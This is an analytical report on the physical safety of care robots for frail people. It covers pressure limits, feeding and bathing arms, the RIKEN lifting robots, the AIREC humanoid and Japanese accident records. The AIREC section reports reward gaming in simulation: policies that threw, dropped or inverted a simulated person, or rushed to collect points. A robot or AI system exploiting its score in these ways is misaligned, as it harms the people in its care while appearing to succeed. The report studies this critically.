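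Pain may also be a poor warning sign in a frail person. Diabetes, for example, can deaden the nerves, so a person may feel an injury late or not at all.

### Long contact and frail skin

*Safety Assessment of Rehabilitation Robots* (Bessler, Prange-Lasonder and colleagues, 2021), the review of walking robots cited earlier, concludes that the factory limits may suit a physiotherapist who bumps into a machine but not an elderly person or a patient. It also considers the limits valid only for accidental contact, whereas a care robot touches people on purpose, often for minutes at a time.

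A pain threshold measured by pressing on a single point can be more than ten times too high for a robot that holds someone. In the study of 40 men, such pressing began to hurt at average pressures of about 220 to 1,130 kilopascals. Pressure all the way round a limb, as from a cuff, began to hurt healthy people at 16 to 34 kilopascals and people with chronic pain at about 10 to 18. In one experiment, pressure at half the level that first caused pain became painful within a few minutes. In another, two or three measurements at the same spot left bruises, redness or grazes.

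Even an ordinary lift comes close to the lower range. A 50 kg person weighs about 490 newtons. If two robot forearms support that weight over a total of 480 square centimetres, the average pressure is about 10 kilopascals, or 20 if only half that area is in contact. The pressure would be higher under a shoulder blade or hip bone. These numbers do not prove that a lift would hurt, because being carried is different from wearing a cuff, but they leave only a small margin for a poor grip.

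Skin is injured at lower pressures when it is also dragged sideways, according to a 1958 finding cited in *Evaluating lubricant performance to reduce COVID-19 PPE-related skin injury*, a study of protective masks. This shear force also reduces the skin's blood and oxygen supply.

Guidance for personal care robots includes a limit for shear stress, which is about 40–45 kilopascals for three minutes of contact and 25–30 kilopascals for 23 minutes. Bessler and colleagues warn that the limit comes partly from tests on pig skin, which is considerably thicker than human skin, and that the safe level for patients should be clearly lower. Ageing also makes skin stiffer, and stress rises faster with friction in stiff skin. Designers of lifting robots therefore have no accepted limit for how hard and how long a robot may press on an 85-year-old.

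Researchers can fill some of the gaps without putting frail people at risk. Peiros and colleagues built a mechanical shoulder that a robot can lift and turn as if it were a patient's. Motors resist movement at whatever angle the researchers choose, so the device can imitate a healthy joint or a very stiff one. In their design calculation, the robot has to detect a resistance of only about 1.2 newtons at the point where it holds the arm. Trials on the mechanical shoulder would be a sensible first test for any robot that dresses or lifts people, because stiff shoulders are common in care homes. The device measures forces at the joint, so separate tests would have to check for skin damage.

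### Feeding and bathing

Feeding is mechanically the simplest of these jobs, because the arm carries almost no weight and can retreat at any time. But a fork could injure someone's gums with a force that would be harmless from a padded gripper. If the fork's four tips have a combined area of 2 square millimetres, a push of 5 newtons produces 250 newtons per square centimetre, more than twice the highest average pressure at which the 40 men began to feel pain.

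*Embodiment Meets Environment* (Wu, Tong and colleagues, June 2026) describes a control system tested on two robot arms, a Kinova Gen3 and a Franka Panda. The software builds a three-dimensional map of the room, the people in it and the tool the arm is holding. A language model suggests preferences for the situation, such as not blocking the user's view of the television. The researchers set fixed safety rules, such as a minimum distance between the robot and a person. A filter checks each movement command and changes it as little as possible to keep it within the safety rules.

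A feeding robot has to touch the person's mouth, so a minimum distance can't protect them. When the food enters the mouth, the system switches to compliant control with force feedback, and it makes an emergency stop if the force exceeds a set limit.

Five people took part in each of two tasks: eating with the robot's help in the company of others, and preparing a meal beside it. They were between 20 and 26 years old, and the paper mentions no disability or frailty among them. In the feeding task, participants rated the system as safer and better behaved than a version without the rules. The arm held a sharp knife during meal preparation, so the researchers did not test the version without the rules, which would have been too dangerous. One participant felt safe because the robot turned the blade away as they moved.

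These ratings measure how safe young adults felt, not how often the arm would hurt someone. Even if none of the five were injured, that would be statistically compatible with a true injury rate of up to 45% per person. An older user might also behave differently, for example by coughing, turning away suddenly or clamping her teeth on the fork.

The same project tested bathing only in simulation. The table below gives the share of time the Kinova arm followed all its rules. Some of these rules are only preferences, so breaking one doesn't necessarily mean a collision.

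| Simulated task | With the full system | With perfect knowledge of the scene | Without the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding someone who is watching television | 96% | 100% | 35% |
| Feeding someone in company | 90% | 95% | 36% |
| Bathing someone in a bathtub chair | 75% | 83% | 34% |
| Bathing someone in bed | 66% | 74% | 42% |

The bathing tasks had the worst results. Better cameras would solve only part of the problem, since the arm broke a rule about a quarter of the time in bed bathing even with perfect knowledge of the scene. The paper's text gives the system's range as 82.8% to 96.1%, which leaves out both bathing results. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the safety guarantee depends on perception. If the software misjudges where a person is, the filter measures the required distance from that mistaken position.

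Companies already sell feeding arms, including Obi and the Neater Eater, which Wu and colleagues cite. A Japanese model called My Spoon appeared in a robotics journal in 2003. There is little evidence from everyday use. Of the 87 studies that Nanavati and colleagues reviewed, only one tested a complete feeding system outside a laboratory, and only one did so for bathing or grooming. The bathing equipment in Japanese care homes works differently, so we can learn little from its record about an arm that has to follow the skin with a sponge.

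Limiting the arm's force would not prevent people from choking on or inhaling food, as in the Yokkaichi deaths, because a force sensor on a fork can't detect whether someone has swallowed the last mouthful. An arm that waits for the user to ask for each bite might lower the risk for people who can pace themselves. A resident with dementia may ask for the next bite too soon, so a worker would need to watch her about as closely as when feeding her by hand. To compare robot feeding with hand feeding, researchers would have to count choking incidents and mouth injuries per thousand meals.

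### Robots that carried people with a caregiver's help

Humanoid lifting began in Japan, where the research institute RIKEN introduced RI-MAN in 2006, a robot that could hold and carry a person-sized load in its arms. Its developers argued from the start that such a robot needs a sense of touch. In *Development of the Tactile Sensor System of a Human-Interactive Robot "RI-MAN"*, Mukai, Onishi and colleagues (2008) recommend covering nursing robots with soft touch sensors for safety and better handling.

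The next robot, RIBA, could lift a person weighing up to 61 kg, according to RIKEN (2009). It had touch sensors on its arms and soft foam covering its body. Mukai, Hirano and colleagues (2010), in *Development of a nursing-care assistant robot RIBA that can lift a human*, had the caregiver watch the patient, make the decisions and guide the robot by touching it, while the robot did the lifting.

RIBA moved through a series of postures that engineers had set in advance and software joined together. Because a patient's position varies from one lift to the next, Mukai, Hirano and colleagues added a way to adjust the lift based on where the sensors detected contact, and tried it on a life-size dummy. The caregiver still had to do some physical work, such as lifting the patient's legs, and had to adjust the robot for people of different heights.

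RIKEN (2011) announced that RIBA-II could crouch and lift a person weighing up to 80 kg from a futon on the floor. Its rubber sensors could also estimate the person's weight by touch, which helps determine how much upward force to apply. RIKEN overstated the case when it said the sensors guaranteed patient safety, because a sensor can only detect a bad grip, and someone still has to know which pressures are harmful.

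In 2009 RIKEN expected robots like RIBA to reach the market soon. The last robot in the line, Robear, came out in 2015 and also lifted up to 80 kg. A person still had to control it by guiding its arm or using a tablet. According to CIO's *Japan's teddy bear nurse robot gets a softer touch*, RIKEN did not plan to sell Robear, and its project leader, Toshiharu Mukai, said a commercial robot would have to be much simpler and cheaper.

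### How AIREC learned to lift

In *Into My Arms* (November 2026), Miller, Almheiri and colleagues at the University of Edinburgh, Waseda University in Tokyo and other institutions reported that a humanoid robot lifted a medical mannequin from a bed, carried it to a wheelchair and set it down without a caregiver intervening. They believe this is the first such transfer by a humanoid. The robot, AIREC, has a wheeled base and 35 directions of movement.

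They trained the control program by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score and gradually changes its behaviour to score higher. The trained program, called a policy, picks the next movement based on the robot's current state. They did all the training in simulation, running 2,048 copies of the scene at once on a single consumer graphics card. The policy performed well after about an hour.

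The simulated person was a jointed figure that stood 155 cm tall and weighed between 11 and 33 kg. For comparison, Miller and colleagues trained the robot with the same learning algorithm but a simpler score, which rewarded it for bringing its hands to the person and the person to the wheelchair. The robot trained this way threw the simulated person, dropped them, or picked them up by the head or one thigh.

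The researchers then moved the wheelchair further away, put an obstacle in between, and trained the baseline five times from different random starting points. One version carried the person upside down by the ankles, two threw the person overhead and behind the robot, and a fourth flipped the person through a full turn. Only the fifth succeeded. The simple score rewarded reducing the person's distance to the wheelchair and did not penalize throwing them.

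Miller and colleagues changed the score in three ways. They marked eight points on the robot and five on the person's shoulders, thighs and waist, and paired them to encourage a more comfortable hold. For each pair, the score is 1 − tanh(d ÷ k), where d is the distance between the points and k sets how quickly the score falls. The score is 1 when the points meet and close to 0 when they are far apart. The robot therefore learned to use its forearms and upper arms as well as its hands.

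They also made the reward for transport depend on holding the person close. They multiplied it by a number between 0 and 1, which they called a gate:

gate = 1 ÷ (1 + e^((d − 0.3) ÷ k))

Here d is the largest gap, in metres, between the robot's hands or forearms and the points they should be holding. The robot gets half the transport reward at a gap of 30 cm, and the reward falls towards zero as the gap grows, so the robot no longer benefits from throwing.

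The third addition was a suggested path for the person's body, made of 100 waypoints that curve over the edge of the bed and around obstacles. The robot earns points for coming within 25 cm of a waypoint, so it only has to follow the path loosely. In training, the policy followed the whole path at first and later found its own variations. With all three changes, every version carried the person in much the same way.

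The design works well in simulation, but the score does not measure harm. It rewards closeness, progress, accurate placement and returning to a resting posture, and it penalises tipping over but not pressing hard on the person. A policy could score well while squeezing someone's ribs, just as the baseline policy could score points by throwing.

The same problem appeared in smaller ways. When the researchers rewarded accurate placement at every moment, the robot rushed to the wheelchair to collect points for longer and placed the person less accurately. They fixed this by rewarding only the improvement from start to finish. Under some policies, the robot also leaned heavily on the wheelchair, which could not move in the simulation but would have tipped over in reality. The researchers noticed and corrected this too.

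Miller and colleagues also trained a policy with random pushes of 300 to 500 newtons to the simulated person's chest, to imitate spasms and other sudden movements. Under this policy, the robot learned to wrap a hand over the person's shoulder and hold them closer to its body. A tighter hold makes a fall less likely, but it could also put more pressure on the skin and frighten someone who is trying to get free.

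### The transfer on the real robot

The mannequin was 155 cm tall and weighed 15 kg, less than a third of what many adults of that height weigh. It wore jeans and a jumper, and the researchers had loosely tied its wrists together and its knees together to simplify the task. They tested two wheelchair positions in a replica bedroom.

The researchers recorded movements from the simulation and replayed them on the real robot instead of running the policy live. This was open-loop control, so the robot did not use sensor readings to correct its movements and carried on unchanged if the mannequin slipped. The bed, mannequin and wheelchair had to be placed exactly as they were in the simulation. The hardware test therefore did not examine the main advantage claimed for learned control, which is that it reacts to an unpredictable person.

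The researchers replayed the movements at a third of the original speed, because the real robot's joints responded differently from the simulated ones and the mismatch grew with speed. Some runs still failed, even when the robot repeated a movement that had worked before. The paper gives no success rate.

AIREC also has automatic stops. One halts the robot if its balance point leaves a square 12 cm across. Others halt it when a joint needs too much torque or strays too far from its intended position. These often went off as the robot lowered the mannequin, which weighed only 15 kg, into the wheelchair, and Miller and colleagues could not eliminate the problem. With a real resident, the robot would often halt while the person was partly in the seat and partly in its arms.

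An expert operator steering the robot with a puppet-like controller could not reliably lift the mannequin, because it kept slipping faster than the operator could respond. A home that relied on remote operators as a backup for a learned policy would need to show that those operators could do better.

### Whether AIREC is strong enough

Miller and colleagues calculate that holding a 50 kg person half a metre away would require about 375 newton-metres from each shoulder motor, including the weight of the robot's 25 kg arm. AIREC's motors are rated at 220. The sum works in the same way as the one for a worker's back:

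(50 + 25) × 9.81 × 0.5 = 368 newton-metres

Rounding gravity to 10 gives exactly 375. But this is the load if one shoulder carries the whole person. A robot lifting with both arms would share her weight, so each shoulder would carry 25 kg of the person plus its own arm:

(25 + 25) × 9.81 × 0.5 = 245 newton-metres

That is much less than 375 but still above the rating. The lower figure also fits better with the robot's stated maximum payload of about 35 kg. Lifting a person of that weight with both arms sharing the load would take 208 newton-metres per shoulder, just under the limit. If one shoulder had to bear the whole load, the most it could lift would be about 20 kg.

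The calculation assumes that the arm's weight acts at the same distance from the shoulder as the person's. If it acted at half that distance, each shoulder would need only about 184 newton-metres to lift a 50 kg person, which is within the rating but leaves little margin for a jerk or an uneven grip. A 70 kg person would raise the requirement to 233 newton-metres. None of these figures includes the extra force needed to start a lift or stop a descent. The shoulder may not be the only weak point, since several joints came close to their limits while placing the mannequin.

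The researchers regard strength as an engineering problem because stronger motors exist. RIBA-II and Robear support this view, since both could lift 80 kg years earlier. But stronger motors can also do more damage when the control goes wrong, so force limits would become more important.

### The remaining safety barriers, and the case for a hoist

Miller and colleagues consider safety the deeper problem. Nothing guarantees that a learned policy of this kind won't move dangerously when the situation changes slightly. The policy might lift a thousand simulated people correctly and still fail on a resident whose knee is bent at an unfamiliar angle. Testing it on more bodies would reduce this risk but could not rule it out.

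One possible solution, which Miller and colleagues suggest as future work, is to combine learned control with methods that offer guarantees. The filter Wu and colleagues used is one such method, and it can supervise learned skills. Its rules cover quantities such as distance, direction and speed. A lifting robot would also need rules about pressure on a shoulder blade or drag on the skin, and researchers have not yet established the safe limits for a frail person.

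It would also need to sense the contact. AIREC has torque sensors in its arms but no whole-body touch sensing, which Miller and colleagues call imperative for future versions. The robot may detect that its arm is carrying 15 kg, but not whether the weight is spread along the forearm or resting on one rib. RI-MAN and RIBA needed more help from a caregiver, but they had touch sensors on their arms more than 15 years ago, which gave them more information about the person they were holding.

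Care homes can already buy hoists instead of waiting for humanoids. Miller and colleagues still see a general-purpose humanoid as one attractive option alongside specialised devices, because the same robot could do many caregiving jobs and an improvement in its sensing or control would benefit all of them. It could also accompany someone to places that are hard to reach now, such as rough terrain or an aircraft cabin.

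A robot that can do many jobs may be more convenient and cheaper, particularly for a home that would otherwise buy a separate machine for each, but that is no reason to expect fewer injuries during transfers. The specialised machines are also much stronger, since the Hug and the powered bed and wheelchair can both take someone weighing 100 kg. As for rough terrain, AIREC moves on wheels and had trouble balancing while it reached down to an ordinary wheelchair seat, 45 cm from the floor.

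## How many people have been hurt, and how injuries are counted

Nobody knows how often physical assistance robots injure the people they help. Japan has collected some evidence by surveying care homes and gathering reports of accidents with care equipment. But the survey counted homes with accidents, not accidents per use, and the reports don't include how much people used the equipment.

### The 2020 survey of homes with care robots

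In autumn 2020 Mitsubishi Research Institute, a consultancy, used health ministry funding to send a questionnaire to 1,517 care homes and other services known, mostly from subsidy records, to have care robots. It received 639 replies (42%) and published the results in *介護ロボットの安全利用に関する調査研究事業* (2021). It asked whether using a care robot had led to an accident in the past year that needed medical attention, and also asked about near misses.

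| In the past year | Yes | No | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident needing medical attention | 29 (4.5%) | 563 (88.1%) | 47 (7.4%) |
| Near miss | 89 (13.9%) | 504 (78.9%) | 46 (7.2%) |

If the 639 were a random sample, the usual formula would give this margin of error for the accident figure:

0.045 ± 1.96 × √(0.045 × 0.955 ÷ 639) = 0.045 ± 0.016

The true share would then probably lie between about 3% and 6%. But the homes chose whether to reply, and 878 did not. A manager whose resident had broken a hip might have been more likely to reply, or less likely. If all 47 homes that skipped the question had had an accident, the share would be 12%.

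Of the 29 homes with accidents, 25 reported how many they had. They averaged 2.88 each, or 72 in total, but the median was one, so a few homes must have had many. For near misses, 76 homes gave a number, totalling about 369.

The 4.5% is a share of homes and cannot be converted into a risk per use. A home that used its robot 20 times a day and had one accident in 7,300 uses counts the same in the survey as a home that used its robot once a week and had one accident in 52. The total of 72 accidents cannot be converted either without knowing how often the robots were used. If the 639 homes used their robots once a day on average, the rate would be about 309 accidents per million uses, but at ten uses a day it would be about 31. For a bed sensor that runs all night, it is unclear what would count as a single use.

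The survey covered all 13 items on the official list of care robots at the time, including devices that do not touch the body. Mitsubishi did not break down the 29 homes by type of device, but it noted that most of the near misses homes described involved monitoring devices, because too few homes had the other kinds. Its definition of a near miss included false alarms and missed alarms. The 4.5% could therefore consist largely of residents who fell because a bed sensor did not bring help in time, so it is not a reliable accident figure for machines that lift people.

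### What went wrong

Mitsubishi also interviewed staff at six homes. The worst accident they described involved a monitoring device that a home had installed about two weeks earlier. Staff were not yet used to the buttons, the device was not working properly, and they noticed too late that a resident had fallen and broken a bone. The home also decided that the room was unsuitable for the device because workers took too long to get there after an alert.

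Other problems with monitors were similar, and none involved a machine touching anyone. One home had chosen a setting that delayed the alert by about five minutes, and a worker arrived to find the resident already standing. A worker running with a handset in a pocket accidentally pressed the volume button and missed a notification. Once or twice, staff looked at a delayed video image and thought a resident was still in bed when she was already walking or had fallen.

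The transfer machines had different problems. Some residents nearly fell because they were not far enough onto the machine, and others nearly fell while moving onto it from the bed. A worker at one home noticed that a screw had come out, so staff began tightening the screws when they charged the machine twice a week. Another home replaced a bed with a lower one, and its transfer machine no longer fitted underneath. Staff tried to use the machine anyway, which was dangerous.

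Minor collisions can be left out of the figures if staff don't regard them as near misses. One interviewee said staff sometimes bumped a transfer machine into the toilet door or a wheelchair while taking someone to the toilet, but did not think a small knock counted as a near miss. It probably should count when the resident's skin tears easily.

In the survey, 24% of the 195 homes with a committee on the safe use of robots and other technology reported a near miss, compared with 9% of the other 444. Homes with a committee also reported more accidents (6.7% against 3.6%), though that gap could be chance. Committees probably lead to more reports because they give staff somewhere to report near misses, not because they cause them. Homes that use robots heavily or have already had an accident also have more reason to set up a committee. A home with no near misses on file may have safe machines,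 or its staff may just not be recording near misses.

Mitsubishi suspected that homes were overlooking minor events. It cited Heinrich's law, an old rule of thumb from industrial safety that there are 29 minor accidents and 300 near misses for every serious accident. That is ten near misses per accident, while the homes in the survey reported about five. Nobody has shown that the ratio holds for care robots, so we can't use it to estimate how many events were missed, though the interviews make it plausible that some were.

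### How well prepared the homes were

Of the 639 homes, 84.0% had no manual for dealing with an accident or near miss involving a robot or other technology. Only 81 homes had one, and 18 of those had decided when to revise it next. 40.7% of homes did not review the risks before bringing in new devices.

This is less alarming than it sounds, because 72.6% had a clear internal procedure for reporting such accidents, and nearly all of them used the same one as for any other accident. A resident with a broken wrist needs the same help whether she fell from a machine or a chair. But a general accident form may have no space for the machine's model, its settings or what it was doing at the time, all of which an engineer would need to know.

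Only 7.7% of homes passed information about near misses to the manufacturer. Almost half left that group of questions blank, but the share among homes that answered was still only about 14%. Of the 23 manufacturers that returned a separate questionnaire, 10 had heard from a home about an accident or near miss with the product in question, and six gave homes information about near misses.

This is a serious weakness, because a single home rarely has enough accidents for its manager to recognise a pattern. If a strap slips once in each of 50 homes, every manager may blame a careless worker. The maker could see that the strap was at fault, but only if the homes reported the slips.

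The survey is now six years old and homes have bought many more devices since, so these percentages may have changed.

### The later collections of accident reports

The Association for Technical Aids, which publishes the near-miss cases described earlier, has been collecting reports for the health ministry. It has two sets of records covering April 2023 to March 2025. *厚生労働省、消費者庁、NITEが公開している介護機器に係る事故及びヒヤリハット情報* contains 75 cases that the association took from announcements by the health ministry, the consumer agency and NITE, a public body that investigates product accidents. The other set contains 456 reports that the association gathered through prefectures.

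| | Officially published cases | Reports through prefectures |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 75 | 456 |
| In care facilities | 8 | 389 |
| Deaths | 33 | 1 |
| Serious injuries | 38 | 116 |
| During a transfer | 5 | 87 |
| Mobility scooters | 22 | Not in the ten most common types |
| Wheelchairs pushed by hand or by the user | 3 pushed by a carer | 160 |
| Beds and bed rails | 17 | 72 |
| Hoist slings | 3 | Not in the ten most common types |

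The two sets mostly record different kinds of incident. The official cases are mostly accidents at home or outdoors, and 17 of the 22 involving mobility scooters were fatal. People drove into canals and rice fields, or a train hit them on a level crossing. The reports through prefectures are mostly about everyday events in care facilities. In 19 of them, someone stood up from a wheelchair without putting the brakes on and fell or nearly fell backwards. In another 12, someone leaned forward to pick something up and tipped out.

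Much of this difference comes from how the reports are collected. Official announcements cover serious accidents, while the association invites care providers to report any event, even if nobody was hurt. Neither set is a representative sample of what happens when people use care equipment.

Wheelchairs head the second list at least partly because they are so common. A care home may have dozens of them in use all day and only one hoist, kept in a cupboard, so the 160 wheelchair reports do not mean that wheelchairs are more dangerous per use than hoists. The association also cautions in its database guide that a product did not necessarily cause the events listed under it.

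The wandering monitor, with 40 reports, is the only type of care robot among the ten most common types in the second set. In eight of these reports, the monitor did not detect that a resident had left the bed, and in six, someone had forgotten to switch it on. The 101 reports under "other" may include stand-assist devices and powered bathing machines, but the published totals don't list them separately.

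The number of reports can also change for reasons unrelated to safety. The association received 326 through prefectures in the first year and 130 in the second. Those about wheelchairs fell from 117 to 43, but wheelchair safety did not improve that much in a year. One possible reason for the drop is that providers did not need to send a case if the website already had an identical one, or to report that they had had no accidents, according to answers to common questions from テクノエイド協会 (2024), the association's Japanese name. These rules are sensible for building a library of examples, which now has 434, but they leave out the repeated events and accident-free homes that must be counted to calculate a rate.

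Another rule, which matters more for robots, is that the collection in principle leaves out accidents caused by the product itself. The association's July 2026 call for reports makes exceptions for cases of unknown cause and for poor maintenance or ageing parts. If a software fault made a robot lurch and drop someone, the accident could stay in the collection while the cause was unknown, but would no longer belong there once an engineer had found the fault. The rule is reasonable because the collection is meant to teach staff to use equipment safely, but it makes the collection a poor place to look for design faults. The association explained the original reasoning in *福祉用具の安全な利用を推進するための調査研究事業* (2012), which said that about 60% of serious product accidents came from misuse, carelessness or equipment that did not suit the person or place.

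The cases can still reveal unforeseen dangers. The health ministry's 2024 casebook includes an accident with a mechanical bath that had a stretcher on each side so that staff could wash two people at once. When a worker raised the bath for one of them, it trapped the other's leg. In another case, the cable of a lift's remote control broke and left someone stuck in the bath. The control had failed occasionally before, but no one had paid much attention. The association's online database also includes accidents with equipment that has no motor, such as one in which a person began to slide off a badly placed transfer board.

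Adding the collections together would count some accidents twice. In one casebook example, a leg came off a bed during a transfer and the frame fell on a person's toes. The ministry's list of serious accidents appears to include the same event, at a facility in Osaka in July 2022. The three hoist sling cases in the official set may also overlap with those below.

### Serious accidents with powered machines

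The health ministry's list of serious product accidents is the most useful Japanese record of severe harm because it describes each accident separately. It covers March 2021 to September 2026. Some accidents appear twice, first as a brief notice and later with investigation findings. Counting each accident once gives 92 accidents and 42 deaths. Mobility scooters account for 31 accidents and 23 deaths, and beds and bed rails for 20 accidents and 10 deaths.

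Three people fell from hoists:

- In December 2022, a person in their 90s fell from a sling during a transfer from bed to wheelchair at a facility in Hyogo and died.
- In March 2024, a strap came off while someone in Fukuoka was moving from a wheelchair to a bed. The person fell to the floor and injured their neck.
- In June 2024, a person in their 80s fell during a transfer from bed to wheelchair at a facility in Osaka and was seriously injured.

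The list gives no cause for any of them beyond the loose strap. They do confirm that an ordinary hoist can kill someone.

In January 2020 a wheelchair fell off the platform of a wheelchair lift, and its occupant injured their neck. Investigators found that a rental company had altered the lift to take wheelchairs that were too big for it. Over time this pushed two metal plates out of line, so they no longer pressed the switch that should have stopped the platform at the right height. The lift also had no light or sound to show that it had stopped in the wrong place. The accident would be hard to classify as either "user error" or "product fault", since both contributed.

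Six accidents, two of them fatal, involved powered stair climbers, which carry a seated person up or down stairs while a worker keeps the machine balanced. Investigators reported on four of these accidents, all with models from the same importer. None of the models had a mechanism to stop it tipping forwards. The instructions for one model told users never to let go of the handle on the stairs, and in one of the fatal accidents the worker had let go. When a worker has to make up for a missing safeguard, a single lapse can cause an accident, and this would also be true of any carrying robot that relied on a worker to catch it.

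### Whether a robot has injured anyone

The ministry doesn't call the machine a robot or an exoskeleton in any of the 92 entries. The closest case involves a powered walker. A person in their 90s fell while using one in Aichi in March 2024 and injured a leg, and the cause was still under investigation when the ministry wrote the entry. The walker was a physical assistance robot by the definition used here if it had sensors or automatic brakes, but the ministry didn't include that information in the entry.

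That detail is usually missing. The list names the maker or model in only 10 of the 92 accidents. The others have a general label such as "care lift" or "care bed", which does not show whether a robot was involved. The list also covers only consumer products, so it may leave out machines that the law treats as medical devices. Less serious injuries, such as a torn forearm, would not appear on it.

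Reports of accidents can take months to reach the authorities. The company did not recognise the June 2024 hoist fall in Osaka as a serious product accident until the end of October. The authorities received the report in December and reprimanded the company for missing the deadline.

Japan's public records contain no confirmed case of a robot killing or seriously injuring someone in care. This does not show that the robots are safe, because few homes have the kinds that lift people, and the records often would not show that a robot was involved in an injury. The clearest documented injuries from physical assistance robots are the fractures in exoskeleton trials, where researchers were watching for harm, so ordinary use may also cause injuries that nobody traces to a machine.

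The Japanese records also cover only Japan, so the lack of robot injuries in them does not mean that other countries' databases contain none. In the United States, nursing homes must tell the Food and Drug Administration and the manufacturer about any death that a medical device may have caused or contributed to, and must tell the manufacturer about serious injuries. These rules cover patient lifts and medical exoskeletons. The agency publishes reports in a database called MAUDE but warns against using them to work out how often a device causes harm, because reports may be incomplete or unverified and the agency does not know how many devices are in use. British and European regulators have their own reporting systems.

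### Why a count of reports is not a rate

The number of reports about a machine depends on three things:

reports = number of uses × risk of injury per use × share of injuries reported

A regulator normally knows only the first number in the equation, and has to guess the other three. Two invented machines show how badly this can mislead:

| | Reports | Uses | Share of injuries reported | Actual injuries | Injuries per million uses |
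|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common hoist | 10 | 1,000,000 | 50% | 20 | 20 |
| New robot | 2 | 10,000 | 20% | 10 | 1,000 |

The hoist has five times as many reports, but the robot is 50 times as likely to injure someone. Report counts could equally overstate the robot's risk, because staff who are nervous about a new machine may report every bruise after using it but ignore the same bruise after a lift by hand.

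In *在宅高齢者の転倒・転落に関連した器物・設備およびその使用方法別受傷率*, Tetsuya Shimizu (2025) used ambulance records from 2019 to calculate injury rates for different objects and equipment involved in falls. The records covered people aged 65 or over who had fallen at home and needed to go to hospital. Unlike the accident collections, the study has a denominator, but it includes only people who had already fallen. The results can therefore show which falls tended to cause injury, but not how often people fell while using each item, which may be the figure a care home needs.

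Local accident statistics are another possible source. Hofu's figures, mentioned earlier, sort accidents by age, sex, level of care, cause and injury, but these categories would not show whether someone fell from a machine or in a corridor.

### What homes would need to record

Five pieces of information would be enough to start calculating rates. The association's current form for care providers has fields for some of them, but it is designed to collect examples.

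| Information | Why a rate needs it | What the association's form asks |
|---|---|---|
| Number of uses, including those that staff abandoned partway | It is the denominator | Nothing |
| Condition of the user, such as ability to stand, skin, bones and dementia | A machine used only for stronger residents will look safer than it is | Only as a possible cause, if known |
| Maker and model | Different machines fail in different ways | Maker, product name and model number |
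| Software version and settings | An update can change how the same machine moves | Nothing |
| Outcome, including no injury | It separates injuries from near misses and uneventful transfers | A description of what happened |

Most of this need not add paperwork. A motorised lift could count its own uses and store its software version, as the counters in the St. Louis study recorded how often staff used their lifts. Workers would still have to record the outcome, and they should check the resident's skin again later because a bruise may take hours to appear.

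The number of uses has to be large. When a trial has no injuries at all, a simple rule gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

upper limit ≈ 3 ÷ number of uses

Suppose a home tries a lifting robot with 20 residents, four times a day each for 90 days, for a total of 7,200 transfers. If nobody is hurt, the true rate could still be as high as one injury in 2,400 transfers. At that rate, the 50-resident home in the earlier example, with its 146,000 transfers a year, would have about 61 injuries a year. The trial would have ruled out only a very dangerous machine, though the manager would understandably call it a success.

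Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 transfers without an injury. A single home of that size would need two years, even if the robot did every transfer. Twenty such homes could do it in less than six weeks if they recorded everything the same way and shared the results. They would also have to agree on what counts as an injury, because a home that counts red marks will seem to have a much worse safety record than one that counts only fractures.

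Software updates make the counting harder. If a robot has completed 200,000 transfers and an update then changes how it grips or lowers people, those transfers provide little evidence about the risk from the new movement. The maker could keep the old count after an update that only alters the screen, but someone would have to judge which updates affect safety. Otherwise, most of a robot's safety record could come from versions no longer in use.

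Homes should keep the same record for hoists and manual transfers as for robots. If staff check a resident's skin only after a robot transfer, they will miss any bruises caused by the other methods.

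## How caregivers supervise the machines

Most machines that lift or move residents depend on a worker to notice when something is going wrong and get the resident down safely. Mitsubishi Research Institute based its 2021 guide for staff, *介護ロボットの安全・安心な利用のための手引き*, on its 2020 survey of 639 homes and services. The guide describes 27 near misses with care robots of all kinds. The institute wrote them as teaching examples, based on the survey and interviews, so they show how supervision can fail but not how often it does.

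### One transfer from start to finish

Before using the machine, the worker has to decide whether it suits the resident that day. Mitsubishi recommends assessing every resident before the first use, even one the staff know well, and again after a hospital stay, a new care plan or any other change in her condition. It suggests not using a transfer machine with someone who may suddenly move an arm. But formal assessments can be months apart, and a resident may be much weaker than usual after a bad night. So the worker needs to see her sit up and grip, and to notice new pain or any sign that she doesn't want to go ahead. The worker also needs another way of moving her, because without one they will be tempted to use the machine anyway.

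The next job is to check the equipment, including whatever the worker is wearing. In one of the guide's cases, a worker put on an assist suit while talking to colleagues at the shift handover and forgot the usual check. The belt was loose, and the worker and resident both nearly lost their balance. In another, the band of a suit held a worker's pocket shut, so the worker couldn't get a phone out to answer a call and couldn't have used it to call for help either. Staff who were used to the suit wore their phones round their necks, but nobody had told the others to do the same.

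The worker positions the machine before the lift because its position is hard to correct once it is bearing the resident's weight. With the Hug stand-assist device, the worker has to move the machine in until it touches the resident's knees, then lower the chest pad until it lightly touches her thighs. This puts her chest and abdomen over the pad, so the machine draws her weight forwards instead of pulling her up by the armpits. The worker needs enough space beside the bed to see both points of contact and reach the supports under the resident's arms.

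During the lift, the worker has to watch the resident's face for pain, fright or faintness while keeping track of her hands, hips and feet. The worker can't see all of these well from any one position. In one near miss, a worker stopped raising the machine too early, without checking that the resident's hips had cleared the bed, and her bottom scraped along the bed. In another, a tall resident's feet stuck out in front of the machine, where the worker pushing it couldn't see them, and they hit the door frame. Pausing to look before each change of direction would probably have prevented both.

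The worker must stay in the room, within reach of the stop control, throughout. In one case in the guide, a worker had just put a resident on a transfer machine when another resident's call bell rang. The worker went to answer it and came back to find the first resident distressed. The home had a rule against leaving anyone alone in the machine, but not all the staff knew about it. Only a third of the homes in the survey had included steps for using care robots safely in their written procedures.

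If the machine stops and won't restart, the worker has to finish by hand, using the manual release, if there is one, to lower the resident onto the bed or wheelchair. The bed or wheelchair should stay close by, with its brakes on, until the transfer is over. If the resident can't support herself and the machine can't lower her, a worker who is alone should steady her and call a colleague instead of trying to lift her.

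Finally, the worker records what happened, including any abandoned transfer. When there is a near miss, Mitsubishi advises homes to ask what in the room or the routine made the mistake likely, rather than settle for "carelessness" as the cause. It says they should then reconsider which residents the machine suits and recheck everyone who already uses it. It also recommends changing the surroundings before adding a rule for staff to remember, which is sensible because the home in the call-bell case already had a rule.

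### Learning to use the Hug

*Investigating proficiency using a lift-type transfer support device for effective care* (2022) examined the effect of practice by comparing a Japanese home that had used the Hug every day for more than two years with two homes that had just received it. Observers followed workers through their day shifts and recorded what they did minute by minute. The figures below come from one of the homes new to the device and one unit of the experienced home.

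| | New home, second week | New home, fifth week | Experienced home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time for a transfer with the Hug | 4.6 minutes | 3.0 minutes | 1.5 minutes |
| Transfers timed | 7 | 8 | 30 |
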